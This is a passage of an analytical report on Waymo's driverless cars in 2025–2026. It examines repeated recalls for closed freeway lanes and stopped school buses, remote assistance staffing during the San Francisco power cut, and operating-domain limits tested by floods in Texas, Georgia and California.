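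Accounts differ on when three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, one of the two incidents that the DMV cited. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates it to 5 November. The reported recall filing lists three incidents on 9 November, which Infobae describes as cars driving through roadworks marked off by cones. These may be the same three cars, with one of the dates wrong, or there may have been two separate groups of three, in which case the first belongs among the eight incidents up to 6 November. The discrepancy matters little for judging the repair, because by Waymo's own count three cars entered closed lanes three days after it narrowed its operations.

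In the DMV's other incident, a Waymo car tried to pass a rolling roadblock, also called a traffic break, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Potter dates it to 6 November. AutoSpies reports that the car briefly used the shoulder. An officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. The June software had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo says this improvement applies when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break needs no cones or signs, so the improvement may not have applied.

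### No collisions so far

Waymo emphasises that none of the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused a collision or an injury, but 11 is a small sample. If each incursion had a 24 percent chance of ending in a collision, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing no collisions in 11 incursions. The true risk is probably much lower, since Waymo's cars can still detect and avoid people and machinery inside a work zone. But road crews may be standing where they expect no traffic, and a collision at freeway speed could kill several of them.

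Waymo also calls voluntary recalls "standard steps" in its approach to safety, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. That is reasonable, since a company that files a recall when nobody has been hurt gives the public information it might otherwise have kept to itself, and not every recall is proof of a dangerous car. A second recall for much the same behaviour is more worrying, because it shows that the company misjudged its repair.

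### Why the mistakes came back

The explanation with the most direct evidence is that one label can cover many different situations, such as "passing a stopped school bus". NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers buses that are preparing to load or unload passengers, doing so, or finishing, as well as any bus with its stop arm out. An incident in Atlanta prompted the investigation. A Waymo car came out of a side street on the bus's right, crossed in front of the bus near students who were getting off, and turned left around it. In January's Austin case, by contrast, the car stopped correctly and requested help.

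The counts also suggest more than one cause. By early December 2025, the Austin and Atlanta districts had reported a total of 26 violations, while Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the fault it had repaired. Some of the other violations may not have led to citations. But Atlanta's six violations date back as far as May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), and the fault in the recall first appeared in the August release. Any violation before that release must have had another cause, which the November repair may not have fixed.

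The freeway incidents varied in the same way. In Phoenix the cars drove past signs at closed ramps, in the Bay Area they drove between cones, and on Interstate 280 only the police indicated that traffic had to hold back. If such situations follow the heavy-tailed pattern described earlier, a fix for one could work perfectly and still not help with most of the others.

In Waymo's accounts of both faults, a sensible goal overrode a more important one. A car should usually avoid blocking a bus, and should usually steer away from hazards on a freeway. Reversing the order of two goals in one situation is easy to describe, but the same goals conflict in many other situations, and a change that is right for a school bus might leave a car blocking a fire engine. This interpretation goes beyond the filings, which describe the wrong priorities but don't explain how the software sets them.

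A different explanation is that learned behaviour is hard to change selectively. Koopman suspects this is true of networks that go directly from sensor data to driving decisions, but he calls it speculation. His evidence that retraining can fail is the WIRED article about the school district, but that failure could have had other causes. The district's buses might not have exposed the cars to the circumstances that caused the trouble, or there might have been too little extra training to matter.

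The school bus recall gives some support to a weaker version of Koopman's idea, that changing one part of such a system can cause a failure elsewhere. A change to how the software predicted what other road users would do also altered how cars behaved at school buses, presumably by accident. This doesn't show that such a fault is hard to remove, and the lack of citations since March suggests that this one wasn't.

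Waymo may also have tested its repairs on too few examples. The 13 incursions in the spring happened on only three days, so several cars probably made the same mistake at the same closure. Engineers could have had 13 recordings but only a few different arrangements of signs and cones to learn from. Simulation can create variations of those arrangements, within the limits described earlier.

Proving on the road that a repair works takes many encounters with the situation it is meant to fix. Suppose a car wrongly enters one in every thousand closed lanes, and a repair is meant to reduce that to one in ten thousand. By the rule of three, the cars would have to pass 30,000 closed lanes without a mistake to show this with 95 percent confidence. Waymo's driverless cars returned to freeways 37 days after the May restriction, and nine days after the first cars received the new software. In the school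 bus case, the first cars got the correction six days after the decision to release it. Waymo says it validated that correction successfully. The tests were plausibly too narrow, but this is a guess, because the filing doesn't give their number or variety.

Growing mileage certainly contributed. Waymo's fleet drove about 2 million miles a week in late 2025 and nearly twice that by the second quarter of 2026, so a fault with a constant rate per mile would have caused almost twice as many incidents a week. Higher mileage would not explain why a fault still occurred at the same rate per mile after it was repaired. On freeways, there were at least 13 incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. That is only a slight drop, though it may understate the improvement, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and added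 freeways in Miami in May and Austin in September.

The reported count starts on 1 October, 14 weeks after the cars began returning to freeways. If they entered no closed lanes during those weeks, the June repair may have worked all summer. A new software release, as with the school buses, or a kind of closure that the cars had not encountered before could then have caused the later failures.

### Repairs that seem to have held

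Waymo's first recall concerned a towed pickup and its second a utility pole, and none of its later recalls concerns either. The fleet drove about 170 million miles between July 2025 and the end of June 2026 alone, so the cars have had many chances to repeat both mistakes. A single gentle bump might not lead to another recall, but repeated bumps probably would.

The evidence that the repair worked is stronger for the pole than for the pickup. Cars pass utility poles constantly, including some in alleys, so a failed repair would probably have shown by now. Pickups towed backwards at an angle are much rarer. If a car meets one every 100 million miles on average, the fleet would have had an 18 percent chance of meeting none in 170 million miles. If it met none, the repair could be useless without anyone knowing.

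It is too early to judge the repair for officers directing traffic, which the whole fleet has had only since 6 November 2026.

The school bus repair may become the best-documented success, because school buses are common and many in Austin carry cameras that film passing cars. Closed freeway lanes have no such independent record. To get the ban lifted, Waymo could send test cars past thousands of real closures, have the specialist behind the wheel note every time the software tries to enter one, and give the DMV both the number of mistakes and the number of closures.

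## How do remote helpers absorb rare situations, and how many are needed?

When a driverless car encounters a situation its developers didn't prepare it for, it can stop and request help from a remote worker. Remote assistance lets a company remove the safety driver before its software can handle every rare situation. But the company has to keep enough workers on duty to respond promptly, even when hundreds of cars request help at once.

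### One request for help

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote helpers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and six other developers (May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) described much the same procedure in their replies.

Suppose a delivery van is blocking a robotaxi's lane and the software can't tell whether the van is about to move. The car slows or stops and sends its camera views and a question to an operations centre. At some companies, it also sends a proposed plan. Waymo's system passes the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a path around the van. The car checks the suggestion against its current sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one case described in Waymo's letter, a car delayed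 taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride into that path. Once the request is handled, the agent returns to the pool and may next help a car in another city.

Waymo says its remote agents answer a car's questions in seconds on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of them itself before the agent replies. Some requests are unrelated to driving, such as checking whether the cabin is clean. If nobody answers an Aurora truck, it is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Helpers also do jobs that software can't. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

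### Advice, paths and remote driving

Some helpers only answer questions, such as whether a traffic light is working. Others also suggest a path, though the software still decides how to steer and brake along it. The companies' letters differ on how much a helper may do and on whether remote driving is ever allowed.

| Company | What helpers do | Direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | None |
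| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | None |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | None |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | None |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | None |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph to clear a fast lane, but had used this only in training |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path, nudge it a short distance | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |

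Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that says its staff may drive a car remotely. They can take over to avoid sending someone to move the car by hand, but only at 2 mph or less and after everything else has failed.

Delay matters much more for remote driving than for advice, which a car can wait for while stopped. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 13 feet at 30 mph and about 4 feet at Tesla's limit of 10 mph. The companies that told Markey's office their typical one-way delays reported up to 300 milliseconds, which is short compared with the seconds a person needs to understand a scene.

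### The published numbers

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars request help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, and May Mobility said the numbers could mislead because companies measure them differently.

Cruise had been more open, under pressure. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that its workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles and that it had 1.5 operations workers for every car. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, replied on the forum Hacker News that the mileage figure counted how often a car opened a request, and that the car often resolved the problem before anybody looked. He said people were assisting the cars 2 to 4 percent of the time. The 1.5 workers per car covered a broad operations staff, so that ratio is a poor guide to how many helpers were on duty at once. Neither Vogt nor the Times said how often a car would have done something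 wrong without help.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars, counting parked ones. Together, the vehicles drive more than 4 million miles and provide more than 400,000 rides a week. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* treats the ratio as an important clue to how often the cars need help.

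Waymo's staffing does at least set an upper limit on how much help its cars get. Seventy people working without a pause would have about 11 seconds for each mile the fleet drives, or less than two minutes for each ride. At an average of 20 mph a mile takes three minutes, so the agents could attend to a car for at most 6 percent of its driving time, which means they can't be secretly driving the cars. If they were busy half the time, the figure would be 3 percent, in the middle of Cruise's range. Waymo's cars may therefore need about as much help as Cruise's did in 2023, or much less.

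Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent. Motional credits better lane changing and avoidance. The trend is only weak evidence that its cars need less remote help overall, because the mix of problems can change without the total number of requests falling.

Tesla says its two centres are in Austin and Palo Alto, but not how many people work in them. Zoox says it monitors how busy its helpers are and will take robotaxis out of service if necessary, but it doesn't say how many helpers it has.

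### How many people would be enough?

The average number of helpers at work equals the number of requests per minute multiplied by the average number of minutes each request takes. The fleets in this table are invented.

| | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Cars on the road | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Time between one car's requests | 2 hours | 3 minutes |
| Requests per minute, whole fleet | 25 | 333 |
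| Helpers busy if an answer takes a minute | 25 | 333 |
| Helpers busy if an answer takes 10 seconds | 4 | 56 |

So a third as many cars can need 13 times as many remote helpers. The number of helpers needed depends as much on the time each answer takes as on the number of requests, and answers probably take longer in an emergency because the scenes are messier.

On the ordinary day, 25 helpers would not be enough. Requests arrive at random, and the number in progress would typically vary by about five either way. Helpers can't use idle minutes to handle later requests, so long queues would build up with a staff of exactly 25, while a staff of 40 would nearly always keep up.

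Suppose the company has 70 helpers when the power fails. They can help 70 cars a minute, and each car then drives for two minutes before it needs help again. The fleet settles at 140 cars driving, 70 getting help and 790 waiting about 11 minutes each. Most of the cars are blocking the road, even though the company has nearly twice the staff it needs on an ordinary day.

### The San Francisco power cut

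On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026), answering questions from the CPUC, states that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Traffic lights started to fail around noon, and the cars handled them for several hours. The cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they also request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

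At about 5 p.m. these requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stayed at dark junctions, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most of the city the next day. Sunset was just before 5 p.m., so darkness may have made the junctions harder to interpret, but Waymo's filing doesn't mention this.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that the checks had worked in smaller power cuts. With a small fleet, they took little of the agents' time. If Waymo had the same 70 agents on duty in December as in February, and each answer took a minute, the agents could have answered each of the 829 cars only once every 12 minutes, even if they ignored every other city.

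Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo first claimed that this number was a trade secret, and The Voice of San Francisco reports that a judge reprimanded it for doing so. At most 829 cars stalled, some of them more than once, but Waymo hasn't given the exact number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure counts stops.

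In more than 96 percent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car, which happened at least 63 times according to SFCTA. Waymo also points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been only about one stop for every four or five crossings.

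The available figures don't include how long the stops lasted. The cars would have stood still for a total of 53 hours if each stop lasted two minutes, or 531 hours if each lasted twenty. At a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. California's new reports on immobilised cars cover cases needing manual intervention, so they would probably include the 63 retrievals and leave out nearly all the other stops.

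According to SFCTA, Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, so the company ran short of people to answer both the city's calls and the cars' requests for help.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That is a fair description of how the suspension was handled, since nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the decision to stop the service. Waymo said at the hearing that the utility had been too optimistic about restoring power, and that the company had wanted riders to finish their trips. But Waymo had also chosen a software design in which requests to remote helpers would rise with the number of dark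 signals.

Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, also noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. Helpers may then have to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if they deal with each car separately. The invented example assumes that each answer gets one car moving, but in a real jam an answer may not get any moving.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests for help. An alert now warns staff when questions about dark traffic lights surge, and the company can mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said at the hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the hypothetical power cut, if each car asked for help every 30 minutes instead of every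 three, the number of helpers needed would fall from 333 to 33.

This fix makes sense if the agents nearly always told the cars to go ahead. But if they sometimes stopped a car from driving into cross traffic, Waymo has removed a safety check when it was most needed. The company's filing doesn't include how often agents told a car to wait.

The repair also covers only dead traffic lights. An earthquake would bring rubble, crowds and closed bridges, and the cars would send their remote helpers different questions. Koopman tells Yoshida in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that human drivers react in different ways, but cars running the same software all make the same mistake. If 98 percent of 1,000 cars get a situation right, 20 still get it wrong. He proposes a full rehearsal in San Francisco, like the emergency exercises that American airports must hold every three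 years. Before a disaster happens, a drill could reveal a shortage of helpers that no amount of ordinary driving can reveal.

### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman argues that remote assistance keeps people safe only if a company gets four things right:

1. The car must know when to ask.
2. The helper must understand the scene, including what happened just before the request.
3. The helper must have enough time, and enough authority over the car, to solve the problem.
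4. The helper must seldom make a mistake that the car can't catch.

The first condition is the hardest to meet, because learned software tends to be overconfident in situations it hasn't been trained on. When Waymo's cars hit the pickup that a truck was towing backwards, the software had predicted the wrong path for it, and a helper can't correct a prediction that hasn't been flagged. Remote assistance can therefore help only in rare situations where the software detects its own uncertainty. The third condition wasn't met in San Francisco, where the cars correctly requested help but too few helpers were free to respond.

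Koopman says every incident in the news is a failure of one of the four. This is true only if "fails to ask in time" includes emergencies that unfold in a second, when no request could have helped.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The fourth condition failed shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, on an Austin street with two lanes each way and a turn lane. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three human drivers went past the bus in the lane beside it.

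The Waymo car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another human driver passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, and the driver behind followed, but nobody was hurt.

The car met the first condition by stopping and asking for help. The third condition doesn't seem to have been a problem either, because the car was stationary, which gave the agent time, and a one-word answer was enough to move it. The NTSB hasn't yet described what was on the agent's screen or determined a probable cause, so it is unknown whether the agent had a good view of the bus.

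Markey's office asks whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. It seems unlikely that the agent lacked a licence or that the connection was at fault. The agent was in Michigan, where Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were still out when the car set off.

The office's argument is stronger when it uses the case to challenge the companies' assurance that a car will reject dangerous advice. Waymo says its cars are designed to refuse unsafe paths, and a car can check a suggested path for cyclists and parked vans. But here the agent supplied a fact about the scene. The car had requested help because it was unsure of that fact, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Koopman's example of a helper who gets the colour of a traffic light wrong involves the same problem.

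Relying on one person to answer the question was also risky. The mistaken "No" sent the car past a bus that was loading children, whereas a mistaken "Yes" would have caused only a short wait. Waymo could require two agents to answer "No" to such a question before a car proceeds. If each wrongly said "No" once in a thousand times, independently, both would do so once in a million. The real gain would be smaller, because both would see the same pictures, and the company would need more staff.

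Even a small error rate matters because helpers answer so many requests. The hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars sends 36,000 requests a day, so helpers who are right 99.9 percent of the time would give 36 wrong answers a day, most of them harmless. No company has published its helpers' error rate. Remote help explains only some of the violations in the wider school bus record, because others had different causes.

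### A safety layer, or missing automation?

The companies present remote help as an extra safeguard. Waymo says its cars may ask for help even when they could confidently proceed, and Motional writes that its helpers don't replace capabilities the software should have. But Markey's office says frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Koopman sees nothing wrong with using helpers, but he thinks robotaxis aren't viable for general use without them and that companies should treat their work as critical to safety. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University says the power cut shows a need to regulate remote help.

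Both descriptions can be true of the same fleet. A request for help is a safeguard if the car would have done the right thing anyway, and a sign of missing automation if it would have made a mistake or stayed stopped. The time people spend helping doesn't distinguish the two, for the same reason that the percentage of miles driven automatically revealed so little about the cars of 1995. A car that gets only ten seconds of help in a half-hour trip may still be unable to finish the trip without it.

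The power cut is evidence that the cars depend on remote helpers in at least one situation, because cars that could cross dark junctions stood still when the helpers' answers stopped coming. It also supports Waymo's claim that many of the requests were unnecessary, if the cars now cross such junctions safely without sending one.

Waymo told Markey that improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile and that requests don't grow one for one with mileage. The second statement would be true even if the fleet drove twice as far and sent 90 percent more requests. To drive ten times as far with the same number of helpers, a company has to cut the helpers' time per mile to a tenth. If it cuts that time only to a third, it needs more than three times the staff.

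A steep fall in requests for help per mile, in the same cities and on the same kinds of road, would suggest that the software is taking over work from people. If the rate levelled off, that would suggest that the cars will always need some human judgement. But a company can also lower the rate by programming its cars to request help less often, as Waymo did for blackouts, so a fall is evidence of better software only if crashes, traffic violations and long stops per mile don't rise at the same time.

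A better measure would be how often the helper changes what the car does. The software could record its own best choice before each answer arrives, and the company could publish how many answers changed that choice per million miles. Markey asked all seven companies for a similar figure, the share of sessions in which human input altered the car's plan, but none provided it.

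## How much of the risk goes away when the car is kept to chosen roads and conditions?

Every driverless service also keeps its cars out of situations they handle badly by setting an operational design domain (ODD). Excluding a few bad conditions can remove much of the risk with little loss of service, as long as the company knows which conditions are dangerous and can tell in time that one is coming. In 2026, Waymo failed to do the latter during floods in Texas, Georgia and California.

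### How a company writes and enforces its limits

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes where and when the company's cars can operate without a driver in California. Within the areas of northern and southern California marked on two maps, they can use freeways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways, at every speed limit and at any hour. They can drive in all rain and fog, and are excluded only when snow or ice has built up widely on the road.

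Other companies have accepted much tighter limits. As of March 2025, California allowed Mercedes-Benz's system only on certain freeways, in daytime, at up to 40 mph, and not on flooded highways or in snowstorms or heavy fog, smoke or dust (California DMV, 2025). The speed cap mostly restricts the system to traffic jams.

Waymo's permit is too broad to show much about where the cars actually go. By March 2025 it covered all speeds, but the company didn't carry passengers on freeways until that November. Waymo sets the working limits through what it calls dynamic operating parameters, which can restrict some or all of its cars at certain times, around certain road features or in certain weather. The public statement doesn't list the restrictions in force.

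Routing software applies most of these limits. It searches for the best path through a network of road segments, so if the company removes a segment, no car will plan a route along it. Staff can remove a segment within a shift. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), when one car meets an unplanned road closure, the company can quickly route the rest of the fleet away from it. Waymo also sends fewer cars near events such as parades, and some public safety agencies tell it which areas to avoid. A car that still ends up outside its limits is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

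### Adding up the risk

Let wᵢ be the share of its miles that a fleet drives in condition *i*, and rᵢ its rate of serious failures per mile in that condition. The overall rate is

R = Σ wᵢrᵢ

If the company drops some conditions, the new rate is the same sum over the conditions it keeps, divided by their combined share of the miles. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Condition | Share of miles | Serious failures per million miles in that condition | Contribution to the overall rate |
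|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads, fair weather | 95% | 1 | 0.95 |
| Heavy rain | 3% | 25 | 0.75 |
| Roadworks | 1% | 130 | 1.30 |
| Snow or ice | 1% | 200 | 2.00 |
| All | 100% | | 5.00 |

Four fifths of the failures happen in 5 percent of the miles. A company that stops driving in snow and ice gives up 1 percent of its miles, and its failure rate drops from 5.0 to 3.0 per million miles. If it also avoids heavy rain and roadworks, the rate drops to 1.0, a fifth of the original, with no change to the software.

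The number of trips affected depends on how the miles the car must avoid are spread out. Snow comes in whole days, so if it accounts for 1 percent of the miles, there is no service for three or four days a year. Roadworks are scattered, so the same 1 percent affects many more trips. If trips average five miles and each set of roadworks is a quarter of a mile long, one trip in five meets roadworks and needs a detour.

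Some exclusions have serious drawbacks however they are arranged. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), losing California's freeways could change the cars' routes, the length of rides and the price compared with Uber or Lyft. A 20-mile trip takes 20 minutes at 60 mph and 48 minutes at 25 mph. Avoiding freeways also sends the car through many more junctions, so the risk of the whole trip may fall by less than expected, or even rise.

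This calculation does not improve the first row of the table. The towed pickup, the utility pole and the stopped school buses were all on streets where Waymo intended its cars to drive. If a rare situation is as likely in clear weather as in a storm, avoiding storms does not lower its rate per mile.

The calculation also assumes the exclusions work. Suppose the cars still drive a tenth of the miles in the three bad conditions, because the rain came early or nobody reported the roadworks. The failure rate is then 1.4 per million miles instead of 1.0. It could well be higher, since a company that has ruled out a condition has less reason to prepare its cars for it.

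### A car in Salado Creek

Waymo began service in a 60-square-mile area of San Antonio, Texas, in February 2026. In April one of its empty cars got stuck in floodwater there. On 20 April another empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. Navarro and Clayton (2026) report in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* that the flood carried the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt.

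Two flash flood warnings were in effect around San Antonio that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*, so the flood was foreseeable. The car's sensors had also worked, at least in part, since Waymo's filing describes the fault as a car that "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. Waymo left the filing's space for the cause blank. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributes the fault to decision software with no rule requiring the car to stop for water ahead. That fits the description, but Waymo hasn't confirmed it.

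Waymo's first remedy restricted where and when its cars drove but did not yet change how they respond to deep water. On the day of the accident, the company changed its weather controls and maps so that cars would avoid times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, and the company filed it on 6 May. NHTSA (2026) replied that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required an amended report.

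On 20 May, exactly a month after the new limits were put in place, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the evening rush hour, and an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded street in Midtown. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, Waymo said the water rose before the National Weather Service issued any warning, watch or advisory, and before the company's internal triggers took effect.

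Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the local paper, was in another Waymo that evening. Her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours and ended in an Uber with a human driver, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports. The Waymo first tried to pull over for safety, but chose a flooded church car park. It later drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stood there for five or ten minutes before getting out. Finally it got stuck under a bridge in the right-hand lane, while other cars were getting through shallower water on the left. Knudsen says an agent had to reverse the car out twice. Waymo had told Senator Markey that its agents don't drive the cars, so the agent may have suggested a path backwards that the car then followed, which would look much the same from the back seat.

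Waymo suspended its Atlanta service. Two days later it also paused service in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio because of forecast storms, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. San Antonio had already been without rides since late April. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) adds Nashville to the list. Atlanta service resumed after a week, and by then the other cities had service again, according to a second report by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

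Six months later, on 18 November, Waymo cars blocked traffic at two flooded places in San Francisco before the company suspended service in the Bay Area, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. The following Monday, with more storms forecast, Waymo stopped service at 4 a.m., before the rain arrived. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company gave no date for resuming, during the week of Thanksgiving.

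A weather rule would probably have kept the San Antonio car off the road, because official warnings were already out. In Atlanta the rule failed because there was nothing yet to trigger it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, and Waymo didn't answer. Pausing service across a whole city because of a forecast is safer, but it loses far more service than avoiding only the flooded roads would, and a one-week pause removes about 2 percent of a year's service.

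### Detecting the edge of the domain

A car can use a map and a clock to check its location, the road type and the time with near certainty, but it has to judge some other limits from its sensors. Glen Chou of Georgia Tech said in WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026) that water can scatter the light from a car's lasers, and that cars generally aren't equipped to measure the depth of a puddle. Snow poses a similar problem, since someone has to define "widespread" snow as a number.

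Making the car more cautious also makes it stop needlessly more often. Suppose a fleet driving 4 million miles a week meets a dangerous flood once every million miles and, once every 10,000 miles, a harmless puddle that looks the same. If the cars stop for everything that might be a flood, they will make about 400 needless stops a week to avoid four floods, but if they only slow down, they will drive into all four. Slowing without stopping looks like a compromise between these two errors, though nothing in Waymo's filing shows that its engineers chose it for that reason.

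Stopping isn't always safe either, as Knudsen's first stop showed. Waymo picks a place to pull over by weighing factors such as free kerb space, other road users and the type of road. It uses the same approach for an ordinary drop-off and for a minimal risk condition. That works on most city streets, where there is usually a kerb nearby and traffic is slow.

A driver coming up behind a stopped car has much less chance of avoiding it on a freeway than on a slower road. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard, at 0.7 times gravity, needs about 85 feet to stop from 25 mph and about 345 feet from 65 mph. An impact at 65 mph has nearly seven times the energy of one at 25 mph. Waymo's agents can move a stopped car onto the shoulder, but they are limited to 2 mph, so moving it 50 feet takes 17 seconds.

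Stopping on the shoulder is also dangerous. Human truckers who break down put out warning triangles, but a driverless truck has nobody aboard to do this. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that the federal truck-safety regulator now lets driverless trucks use warning beacons mounted on the cab instead. An association of independent truckers objected that this relaxes safety standards.

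### Widening the domain

Waymo's permits in California show how far a domain can grow.

| Date | Area | Roads | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, driverless testing | Around Mountain View and Palo Alto | Limits up to 65 mph | Fog and light rain |
| 2021, commercial service | Parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties | Limits up to 65 mph | Rain and light fog |
| March 2025 | More of the Bay Area, and parts of Los Angeles County | All | All but widespread snow or ice |
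| November 2025 | The whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California | All | All but widespread snow or ice |
| November 2026 | The same | All but freeways | All but widespread snow or ice |

The first row comes from Traffic Technology Today, the second from a California DMV press release, and the area in the fourth from CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

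Each time the permitted roads or conditions are expanded, some of the excluded risk returns. Suppose that a fleet has one surprise per million miles on city streets, then moves a tenth of its driving to freeways, where it has ten per million. Its overall rate nearly doubles, to 1.9 per million miles, even though the cars drive as well on city streets as before. The fleet's past city driving provides little information about the new situations.

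Waymo's managers expected freeways to be difficult. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov, who called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" when the rides began in November 2025. His colleague Tekedra Mawakana said that the edge cases are different there, and Pierre Kreitmann, an engineering director, gave construction and police activity as two examples. A year later, California barred the cars from its freeways over roadworks and a police traffic break. Waymo had named the right categories in advance but evidently found it much harder to prepare the cars for them.

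Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026 while still testing its cars in winter conditions, the Los Angeles Times reports. If the snow exclusion in its California permit also applies in Colorado, the Denver service will have to stop whenever snow settles widely on the roads. Excluding snow lets the company open in a new city before its cars can handle a normal year of weather there.

It is harder to say how well a car's performance carries over to a new city. Waymo calls its technology "highly transferable" but gives no figures. It says that it completes a thorough validation before driving without anyone at the wheel in a new area. A rule proposed by California DMV (2025) would require most companies to test for at least 50,000 miles throughout the intended domain before applying for their first commercial permit. That distance is enough to detect a car that performs very badly in its new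 surroundings, but little else. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that crashes happen less than once in about 17,000 miles, while human-driven vehicles are in a police-reported crash about once in 301,000 miles.

Crash rates for individual cities are better evidence than recalls, but the recalls do show that the same fault can appear in more than one city. Waymo's cars had trouble with floods in San Antonio, Atlanta and San Francisco, and with closed freeway lanes in Phoenix and then the Bay Area. This is to be expected, since the cars share software.

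### Narrow first, or anywhere from the start

Waymo's strategy is to start in a limited area, validate the cars there, and expand step by step. In the invented example, restricting the driving conditions made the fleet five times safer at once. If surprises followed the power law described earlier, with *a* = 2, a company that kept every condition would need 25 times as many miles of driving and repair for the same gain. But the restricted fleet doesn't drive in snow, so its operator still has all of that work to do when it expands to snowy conditions.

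Tesla has long argued against keeping cars to chosen areas. It says that a system that drives from cameras, without a detailed map of each city, should work nearly everywhere once it works at all, and that Tesla's many customers supply driving data from all kinds of roads. Wayve, a London company planning robotaxi trials there and in Tokyo, also relies on learning from driving data instead of detailed maps. The Next Web sees the floods as evidence for this approach, arguing that nobody can write a rule for every scenario. That is unfair to Waymo, which also relies heavily on learned models. The argument also doesn't explain the San Antonio case, where the car had detected the water, and no one has shown that a Tesla or Wayve car would have stopped.

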